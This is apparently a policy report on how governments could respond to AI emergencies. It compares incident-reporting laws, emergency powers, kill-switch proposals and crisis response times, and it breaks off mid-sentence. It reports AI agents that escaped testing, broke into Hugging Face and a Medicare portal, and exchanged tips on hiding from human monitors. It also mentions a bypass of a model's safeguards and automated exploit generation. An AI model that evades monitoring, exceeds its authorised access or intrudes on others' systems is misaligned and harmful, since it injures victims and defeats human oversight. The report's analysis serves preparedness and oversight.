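
This reply is convincing about missing powers and plans, but it doesn't apply to speed. It also assumes that somebody acts on the findings. Britain was still acting on the findings of its 2016 influenza exercise when Covid-19 arrived. RAND plans to run the Robot Insurgency scenario again and may give participants some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution. Comparing the new groups with the earlier ones would help show which capabilities are worth paying for.

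To learn about the earlier stages, a government would have to start an exercise much lower in the hierarchy. It could send an ambiguous report from an AI company to an agency's public inbox on a Thursday night, without warning staff, and time how long the report takes to reach a minister.

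## Reporting deadlines, plans and legal powers for an AI emergency

At the start of December 2026, frontier AI developers had to report certain serious incidents to California and the European Union, and New York's rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and none required a report to Australia. Governments have emergency powers they could use against an AI system, but most of these powers apply only within a government's own borders, and no government can recall a model once its weights are public.

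### Who has to report what, and when

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice on how developers can comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; the police or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
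| New York's RAISE Act | Developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has happened | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developer learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
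| EU code of practice | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the AI Act | None of its own | Since August 2025, for signatories |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require harm to have happened already. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

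New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, closely follows California's. The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents mainly by their results, such as a death or serious damage to property. The EU's code of practice is somewhat wider because it expressly mentions cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it is debatable whether the EU rules cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

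*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule, under which American developers would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed.

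The table below shows how the four sets of rules apply to the main incidents of 2026. The results involve some judgement, and the New York column shows what would have applied if the state's law had already been in force.

| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California's emergency office | Probably not | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not as written |
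| Medicare breach | No | No | Doubtful | Not as written |
| Edits to the German wiki | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful, though OpenAI did send a report | Probably not |
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards | No | No | No | Yes, if Anthropic's case had relied on the safeguards |

The wiki arguably falls under the American laws because the agents swapped tips on hiding from human monitors, apparently outside any test of that behaviour. California would still have had to show that the exchange materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

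Ortega's proposal does badly because it covers only models that a developer has released to the public. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face and all of it at the Medicare portal. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use of their models, and after 2026 that extension looks essential.

### What a deadline would have changed

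A reporting duty would have been most valuable on 27 June, when OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to agents that were using a package store as a message board. If each of the rules had covered that discovery, a 24-hour deadline would have given officials OpenAI's report on 28 June, 13 days before the agents started breaking into Hugging Face. New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, the EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches on 2 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

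By contrast, a deadline that started when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack would have achieved little. The two companies made that connection on 20 July and OpenAI told the public the next day, well within every deadline in the table that has a fixed length.

Even a slow deadline would have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI had written up the breach by 12 August, so a 15-day rule that covered it would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials, who could not have repaired the Australian server. None of the rules requires a developer to tell the victim or the victim's government. A duty to notify the victim directly would have been more useful to Australia than a shorter deadline for notifying officials elsewhere.

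### False alarms and vague definitions

The usual objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports. Under Ortega's definition, a prompt posted online could count as an incident if it weakened a claim about a model's safeguards, and people find such prompts constantly. An agency with a few dozen technical staff could miss an important report among hundreds of minor ones, as Services Australia missed an email in a busy inbox. The EU code deals with this partly by accepting a short first report and asking for details later. An agency could also sort reports by what the model did, giving priority to those in which it acted without authorisation outside its developer's systems.

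The definition also lets a developer reduce the number of incidents it must report by claiming less in its national security case, which it writes itself. A company that never claimed its sandbox would contain an agent has nothing to report when the agent escapes. The agency receiving the reports would therefore need the power to reject an inadequate case before the model's release, which would bring the proposal close to licensing.

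Harm is easier to define than danger, but defining it can still take years. In a critique of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. That framework also uses the phrase "critical safety incident". A government that wants reports soon might do better to start with a short list of examples and extend it.

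Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes a draft bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious ones. The bill covers more than SB 53 because developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if it hasn't hurt anyone. But the draft as described there has no penalties, so a company that expects a report to embarrass it may have little reason to send one.

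Of the rules in the table, only the EU's carry fines high enough to deter a large developer on their own. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue $300 million, whereas a $1 million fine is trivial for a company raising billions.

### Powers to halt, restrict or take over an AI system

Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, are the only legal power that a government has publicly used to take a frontier model offline. Several other laws might let officials act against a dangerous model, though legislators wrote most of them for other kinds of emergency.

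| Law | Who can use it | How quickly | What it allows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | President, or departments acting for the president | Hours | Putting government orders first; redirecting goods and services | No clear power to shut a model down |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | President | Same day | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Purely American accidents; published information |
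| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if that would take too long | Hours, with a vote in Parliament within seven days | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | Developers and data centres abroad |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Probably days to weeks | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Models never offered in the EU |

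The Defense Production Act is more useful for obtaining help than for stopping harm. It lets the president require a company to put government orders for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, ahead of other customers' orders. A company can have as little as six hours to accept or reject an emergency order. Responders could use the Act to obtain computing power, or priority access to an AI model that can analyse an attack, as Hugging Face needed in July.

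The Defense Production Act does not expressly authorize the government to make a company stop running its own product. The government might try to do this indirectly by assigning the developer's computers to other work, but the developer would probably challenge that in court. Taking over a laboratory would be harder still. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

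The Defense Production Act can also be used much earlier in a response. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could impose similar requirements without a new statute, at least while Congress keeps renewing the Act.

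The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze foreigners' property and ban transactions with them after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This could cut a foreign developer off from American customers, banks and rented data centres within a day. The Act would not have helped with OpenAI's tests in July, because an American company was running its own model on its own account. It also exempts "informational materials", and a developer that publishes its model's weights could argue that they qualify.

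Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wire communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether a data centre would count as such a facility, or whether a rogue agent with no state behind it could amount to a threat of war.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is the broadest of these laws. Ministers can use it before any damage occurs, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Emergency regulations can requisition or destroy property and can change existing law. Ministers must first be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

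No British government has used these powers, even during Covid-19, when Parliament had time to pass a separate Act. Officials would therefore draft the first such regulations during an AI emergency, probably without much technical knowledge of what to order. They could save hours by preparing in advance an order to disconnect a named system and checking with data centre operators that it would work.

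The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four written for AI. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It would normally have to evaluate the model first and give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten that period in an urgent case. The fines have been available only since August 2026, so nobody knows how fast the procedure would be in an emergency.

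All four laws fail against a model whose weights are public. A government can order the developer to take down the download page, but copies will already be running on computers it cannot find. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is particularly concerned about increasingly capable open-weight models from Chinese developers, and calls for stronger safeguards before an "irreversible release". That is sensible, because after release it is too late to intervene through the developer, but British safeguards would not bind a company in China.

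### Would a kill switch help?

British politicians spent much of the autumn arguing about an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It would give ministers last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or particular AI systems inside them, in an AI emergency. The text, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would only allow ministers to create these powers through later regulations, so passing it would not make the powers available immediately. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, supporters want the powers for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security.

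Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported. Ministers rejected the idea in September. They argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

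Switching off an American model in Britain could protect people there if the dangerous agent is running in a British data centre, or if British hospitals and power companies have connected their systems to the model. It would not stop the model from running in Virginia.

The risk of false alarms is a stronger objection. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and thousands of businesses unconnected to the emergency, so turning it off could easily cause more harm than the agent. Sobel's second option, shutting down a particular AI system, would do much less collateral damage, and a government should always try that first. But it requires somebody to know which system to stop, and in July 2026 neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that for nine days.

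A minister who can switch off any AI system at short notice could also abuse that power, by using it against a company that had annoyed the government or during an election. As a safeguard, regulations made under the Civil Contingencies Act expire unless Parliament approves them, and AI shutdown orders could follow the same rule. The government could also be required to publish its reasons and compensate companies that lose business through a mistaken shutdown. These conditions would apply after the shutdown, so they would not slow it.

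Ministers could probably already order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act, so a kill switch would mainly help operators prepare. They would know in advance who could call them, how to verify the caller and what they would have to disconnect. Much of this preparation could start without the amendment.

### Britain's October programme and new Cabinet committee

The British government preferred to build its own expertise and adjust existing law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan listed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. A reporting duty that applied only to commercial developers would not cover incidents reported by the institute.

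The programme followed on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, because it could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. The institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, and the NCSC are working out how to respond to such incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

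That is the right problem to work on, and few other governments have said they are doing so. But the announcement gave no size, budget, start date or lead department for the new capability. British officials can draw on years of research at the institute, but an official facing an escaped agent in December 2026 would still have had to improvise most of the response.

The programme's cyber defences were further along. In a speech the same day, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). If a similar service had flagged the Medicare portal's weakness and Services Australia had fixed it in eight days, the agent might not have been able to exploit it. Faster repairs also work against undetected attackers.

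Much of the rest depends on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the start of December. It would bring data centres and IT providers under cyber security regulation and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Because the victim would have to report, this suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim noticed the intrusion, but it would not help if a British operator failed to notice an intruding agent.

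The bill's new rules do not cover government departments. The government has promised only to review whether they should, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). So if an AI agent broke into a British benefits website, the bill would not oblige the department to report it within 24 hours. In late November, somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

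On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI incidents. It is meant to help officials learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, but it leaves the details to later regulations and consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The objection has some force, because Parliament would approve the power before seeing its limits. However, a power that covered only British companies would miss OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every leading Chinese developer.

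Britain would find it hard to enforce an inspection in San Francisco if the American government objected. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some frontier models, and the institute had only recently resumed its tests in October. If the institute needed urgent access to a dangerous model, it might have to get permission from both the developer and the American government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents. It also listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

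On 30 November Burnham announced the last part of the British arrangements, a Cabinet committee on AI that the prime minister will chair. Britain's slow start in February 2020 suggests the committee could save time, because a prime minister who regularly discusses AI with colleagues is less likely to mistake an AI emergency for a department's routine business.

But the committee is a policy body, responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe, so COBR would presumably still run an emergency. There is also a prime minister's AI taskforce, a cross-government cyber programme under the security minister, and work on agents at three organisations. The ministerial groups that Britain set up in March 2020 duplicated each other's work within weeks. The government could avoid repeating this by publishing one page setting out who leads on an escaped AI agent, who deals with its victims, and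 when the matter goes to COBR.

A House of Lords committee said in November that the government's legislation was not keeping pace with threats to national resilience. Martin (2026) noted in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the cyber bill had been in development for more than five years. A new statute for each kind of AI incident would arrive too late. This is a reason to pass general powers and practise using them, though such powers are also the most open to abuse.

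### An Australian AI crisis plan

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, committed the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the charity Good Ancestors, argued in Open Forum that the government should instead add AI as its own category and write a separate AI crisis plan. They pointed out that a cyber plan does not fit an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, because nobody has broken into a computer.

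Their plan would introduce AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts to the National Coordination Mechanism before a crisis. It would also list the available responses, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems, and specify who can authorise each one. They want the government to extend its critical infrastructure law to large providers of AI computing, so that it has legal authority as well as contacts. China already has severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response process, but it has not publicly shown how fast the process works.

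The main objection to a separate AI plan is that governments cannot write a plan for every technology, and that adding a category creates more disagreement about which plan applies. The Medicare breach partly supports this objection, because officials were slow to escalate it even though the existing cyber plan applied.

A plan would help more with incidents in which AI causes something other than a computer breach. It would also need little money, since it would mostly take officials' time. Even if ministers did not want a new plan, it would be worth deciding in advance who can ask a data centre to isolate a system, and Australia could add that to its existing cyber plan.

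### Who should lead in Washington?

Many US agencies could claim responsibility for responding to an AI incident. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that CAISI, the government's centre for assessing AI models, lead work on AI risks across agencies. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would prepare contingency plans for particular risks so that the government could act sooner. CNAS also recommended regular exercises with companies and a plan to make information-sharing compulsory if voluntary sharing proved inadequate.

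CAISI is a natural choice for assessing what a model can do, since companies already give it access to their models and it helped assess Anthropic's repairs in June. It is a less obvious choice for running an emergency, because it is small, cannot order companies to do anything, and is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports. CISA has contacts with victims, the FBI has investigators, and neither reports to Commerce.

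One way round this is to separate the technical lead from the operational lead. CAISI would tell everyone else what the model was doing and whether a proposed fix would work, while another agency ran the response. Britain does something similar in COBR, where scientific advisers inform the meeting without chairing it. This arrangement does not settle which agency should deal with the developer, and the task force Trump created in October has not publicly settled that either.

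Centralising the work can weaken checks on the evidence. Commerce acted quickly when it acted alone in June, but no other department had a chance to question its evidence. An AI lead with its own experts and powers could make the same mistake more often. CNAS's joint working group would reduce this risk if its members had a right to see the evidence before an order went out, even if they had only a few hours to object.

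### Finding experts in time

Any of these bodies would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies, universities or nonprofits. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reported in November 2025 that even the American government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. An agency that started hiring on 26 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission, would have finished a three-month process on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report on the breach.

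Each way of bringing in outside experts has limits. One lets agencies borrow staff from other employers and share the cost with them, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another lets agencies appoint consultants, who are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. A third puts fewer limits on the work but has no way to share the cost, so a researcher might have to take a large pay cut.

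Security clearances can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many crisis roles require clearances that only American citizens can obtain, which rules out a large share of AI researchers in the United States. Many of the rest own shares or options in AI companies, and conflict-of-interest rules could force them to sell before a few weeks of government work.

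LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up in an emergency. Their regular jobs would be protected, as those of military reservists are. Less ambitious options include paying contractors a retainer so they can start at once, and having each agency list the AI experts it already employs.

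A reserve would probably save more time than any other measure in this group, because vetting is slow and the government can do it before an incident. But most of the reserve's members would work for a handful of companies. In an incident like July's, OpenAI's experts would be busy with the company's own response, and the public would have good reason to distrust an investigation by its employees. Experts from rival companies have the knowledge but also a commercial interest in the result. The reserve would need enough people from universities and nonprofits to investigate any one company without using that company's staff.

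Cost is a weaker objection to a reserve. LawAI argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be far too expensive, and that AI changes so fast that the most current expertise is usually outside government. A reserve avoids most of that expense because the government pays its members mainly for training and the weeks they serve.

A government may also need fewer people than these plans suggest. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days with OpenAI's records and produced the best public account of what its agents did. OpenAI had invited them, so they could start without a long hiring process. An agency could probably do comparable work within a week of an incident if it had a small team on retainer, some unclassified office space and the legal right to demand the same kind of records.

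### Coordination across borders

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own, so in an emergency they would mainly need a quick warning from Washington or Beijing and help stopping the model. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four principles is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Another is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Britain is also offering other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could help governments that have nobody to analyse a suspicious model.

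The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, reported on closed-door sessions where experts discussed "red lines" that states could measure and enforce, and the institutions needed to prepare for serious AI incidents. CNAS recommended that the United States discuss real-time incident response with its adversaries as well as its allies. Open Forum's proposed Australian plan includes direct lines of communication with the United States.

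Governments may hesitate to warn each other because they treat their AI capabilities as secrets. An American warning about an escaped agent would reveal something to China about what American models can do. An embarrassed government might also wait, hoping to fix the problem quietly. A compact among twenty governments is likely to be vague, because any one of them can refuse to sign a firm deadline.

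States have accepted a narrow duty to report accidents before. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, and admitted it only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to notify others at once of an accident that could send radiation across their borders. They reached agreement within five months, during the Cold War, because the duty was limited and every country could see that it might be affected by an accident elsewhere.

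An AI version could be equally limited. A government that learned that an AI agent had acted without authorisation on computers in another country would phone that country's cyber agency within 24 hours, using a contact list that officials test every few months. It would not have to name the model or explain how the agent got out. Such a rule would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had told American officials about the Medicare breach in August, so governments would also have to require developers based in their countries to report such incidents to them.

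## The response times compared and applied to four kinds of AI incident

In the cases below, the longest delays usually came before the government knew of the danger or senior officials took it seriously, or after the decision, while somebody carried it out. Convening and deciding clearly took longest only in the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, where the whole response lasted a long weekend.

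| Case | Until a government body knew | Until officials treated it as serious | Until they decided | Until the decision took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, Britain | Clock starts with China's reports | 62 days, to the prime minister chairing COBR | 14 days to general advice, 21 to the lockdown | Advice at once; regulations 3 days after the announcement |
| Covid-19, Taiwan | Same day | Same day | Same day, for checks on flights | Same day |
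| US rescue fund, 2008 | Clock starts with Lehman's bankruptcy | 5 days, to the request to Congress | 13 days | 25 days, to the first payments |
| SVB depositors, 2023 | Clock starts with Thursday's run | About 1 day, to the bank's closure | Just over 2 days | Under 1 day |
| WannaCry, England | About 4 hours 20 minutes | Almost 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes, to choosing a lead | About 2 days to fix 44% of doctors' practices |
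| SolarWinds | About 260 days | No further delay | Same day | 1 day to disconnect Orion; months to remove the hackers |
| PHP2Shell | Britain knew before the fix | No further delay | Same day for advice; 5 days for the American binding order | About a quarter of exposed services fixed in 6 days |
| United 93, 2001 | 39 minutes, to air defence | 3 to 8 minutes, to the vice president | Seconds | 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector; never reached its pilots |
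| E-mini pause, 2010 | Continuous price data | Automatic | Automatic | Immediate |
| Medicare breach | 83 days | 9 days | About 5 days | Repairs under way about 4 days after the email |
| Hugging Face breach | At most 5 days | At least 4 more days, to knowing the cause | Not public | Not public |
| Claude Fable 5 order | Not public | Not public | Within 3 days of the model's release | About 90 minutes |
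| Cryptographic weaknesses | Not public | Not public | Not public | Years, to replace the cryptography |

The cells give the length of each stage, and some stages overlapped.

### Which conditions went with a fast response

Thirteen cases are too few for statistics, and most were chosen because they were well documented. But comparing them can rule out some simple explanations and suggests which conditions mattered most.

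Early notification comes closest to being a requirement for a fast response. Taiwan, the American bank regulators, the Chicago exchange and Britain's cyber agency all learned of the danger either beforehand or within about a day. But early notification was not enough by itself. Britain and Taiwan heard about the cases in Wuhan on the same day, but Britain took two months to involve its prime minister. English hospitals had eight weeks' warning of the weakness that WannaCry later used.

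Having powers already in law also mattered a great deal, as the contrast between the AIG loan and the rescue fund showed within a single month. Britain in 2020 was again an exception. Its lockdown regulations relied on a public health Act from 1984, so ministers had the power all along but hesitated to use it. If Ball is right about Lehman, the Federal Reserve also had a power it could have used but didn't.

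Having a named lead saved time when the lead controlled what had to be stopped or restarted. The FAA's Command Center could ground aircraft, and the FDIC could reopen a bank. Britain also had a named lead in January 2020, the health department, but its lead role probably delayed the prime minister's involvement. So a plan that names a lead should also specify when the lead has to hand over.

Clear triggers explain only part of the difference in response times. The exchange's price rule worked because crossing the threshold stopped trading automatically. COBR agreed a trigger level at its first meeting on the virus, but this had no obvious effect on when ministers acted. Taiwan started checking flights because of an online post, without any numerical threshold.

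The evidence for rehearsal is the weakest. The FDIC had closed hundreds of banks, but that was experience more than rehearsal. The United States rehearsed a pandemic much like Covid-19 in 2019 and still responded slowly, partly because nobody fixed the problems the exercise had exposed. Australia had tested its procedures for cyberattacks, but officials didn't use them to escalate the Medicare breach.

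A hard deadline makes people decide, but not necessarily well. Officials met a Sunday night deadline for both Lehman and SVB, with opposite results. The Claude Fable 5 order doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because Commerce acted within three days with no rehearsal, published trigger or outside deadline. Commerce had a usable power and needed nobody else's agreement, which is probably the quickest way to get a decision but also the easiest way to get a bad one.

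### Why leaders recognise crises late

Crisis management researchers have found similar patterns in riots, floods and industrial accidents. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) gives three reasons why governments miss an emerging crisis. Some threats look like normal operation until the damage is well under way. Others are visible, but people disagree about whether they are threats. Even an agreed threat has to compete for attention with the urgent problems governments deal with every day.

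SolarWinds is an example of the first problem, because the malicious updates carried a genuine signature. The Medicare breach is closer to the second, because technical staff saw a weak server and nobody had asked anyone senior whether it was something more. Britain in February 2020 had the third problem. These problems need different remedies. Better monitoring can reveal a hidden intrusion, but it won't make a busy minister read about it. To reach the minister, a government needs a rule about who must be told, or an official with the standing to interrupt.

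People can also respond competently to the wrong problem. Boin and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread a warning signal, applied the correct procedure for the fault they thought they had, and made things worse. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly repaired the package store that the agents had broken into, which was the right response to a software failure, and then resumed the tests.

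*The Crisis Approach* also warns that inquiry reports make crises look more foreseeable than they were, because the signals stand out only once people know what happened. This is a fair defence of the Justice Department's staff, whose only sign of trouble in May 2020 was one odd server, but a weaker one in Australia, where OpenAI had reported the problem in writing.

The same research links early detection to experienced operators and to organisations that tolerate false alarms and encourage people to admit failures and near misses. That supports Australia's idea of protecting AI companies that report promptly. It also suggests that staff will call the prime minister's office less often if their agency embarrasses them for needless calls.

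### When central control helps and when it slows the response

Many of the studies cited in *Decision Making and Coordinating* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016) find that decisions tend to move upward as a crisis grows, although the chapter treats top-down command as something of a myth. *The Crisis Approach* argues that delegating authority usually makes a response more resilient. Central officials should mostly hold back, but take charge if the organisations involved clash or the emergency overwhelms local capacity.

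Most of the table fits this advice. Air traffic managers grounded aircraft, a researcher stopped WannaCry and Australian technicians repaired their server without waiting for the centre. Two health bodies clashed over who led the response to WannaCry, a dispute that a central official could have settled in minutes.

The examples of banks and pandemics suggest that the centre should also step in because some actions seriously harm people outside the responder's own organisation. After suicide bombers struck London in July 2005, the authorities had to decide when to restart public transport. Keeping it closed left the city in chaos, but restarting it could have been disastrous if there were more bombs. No station manager could reasonably have made that choice for the whole city. Deciding whether to close a data centre that also serves hospitals is a similar choice.

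This research is harder to apply to AI, however. The people nearest to a flood are victims and rescuers, who want it to end, but the organisation nearest to a frontier AI incident is often the developer, which may also want to protect its reputation. Delegating to whoever is closest would then mean trusting the company that caused the incident. Governments could avoid this by delegating to their own technical staff and giving them access to the developer's records.

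### An AI agent's intrusion discovered afterwards

The four incidents below are hypothetical. The claims about who would know first, how fast the harm would grow and which stage would take longest are inferences from the cases above and, where available, recent data.

Either the developer or the victim could discover that an agent had broken in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers breaches investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Victims were the first to detect the intrusion 52% of the time, and the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days for espionage. The Medicare agent's intrusion went unnoticed for up to 54 days, which is well within the normal range for human hackers. Mandiant sees only breaches that somebody eventually found, so the true figures are probably worse.

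Harm from such an intrusion often stops growing before the response begins, because the agent has finished its task. The harm can start growing again if other intruders find the same weakness or the agent passes on what it stole. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. OpenAI's agents exchanged tips and files in 2026, so a similar handover between agents is plausible, though there is no public record of one.

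Detection would take the longest, followed by notification. A faster crisis meeting would help very little, but technical staff could still fix the weakness, replace stolen credentials and ask the developer for a full record of what the agent did.

They would also need to save their own evidence before it was deleted. Many organisations keep activity logs for 90 days. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on day 83, so a victim with that policy would have had a week left to copy the relevant logs. If the victim had waited until the prime minister's office got involved on day 92, the logs from the day of the breach would have been gone. The disclosure about the German wiki came after 103 days, also past the 90-day limit. An order to preserve logs takes little effort and does no harm, and any agency could let its duty officer give one as soon as a developer reports an incident.

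### An AI-driven attack on widely used software

Attackers are increasingly the first to know about a serious software flaw, ahead of security researchers and the software's maintainers. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available. A few flaws exploited secretly for months could heavily skew that average, so not every fix necessarily arrives a week late, but a government still cannot treat the release of a fix as the start of the emergency.

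AI is probably shortening the interval further. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Greig (2026) reports from the same research that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. An AI research agent found one of them, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

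Other results suggest what a well-funded attacker could do. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an OpenAI project that reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system. It produced 948 working attacks in 30 hours for $1.2 million, or about one every two minutes at $1,270 each. These attacks give full control of a computer to somebody who already has limited access to it, so an attacker would still need another way to get that access.

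Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports a real attack in which AI agents broke into a medical imaging application through a previously unknown flaw after a day of failed attempts. Criminal groups and state-backed hackers are now using teams of agents to speed up multi-step intrusions, according to Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. These uses of AI are recent. Kutscher did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025, most of which came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

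Defenders have not sped up to match. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, summarising Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says the median time to install a fix has risen from 32 days. Even urgent fixes take time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that on the day of the PHP release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked.

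Execution would therefore be the slowest stage, and the growth formula shows how much depends on the attack's doubling time. Suppose that a flaw affects 30 million servers, roughly the number of PHP services that still lacked the fix after six days. Attackers control 1,000 of them when the fix comes out, and their software spreads by itself, doubling every six hours. After *T* hours they control

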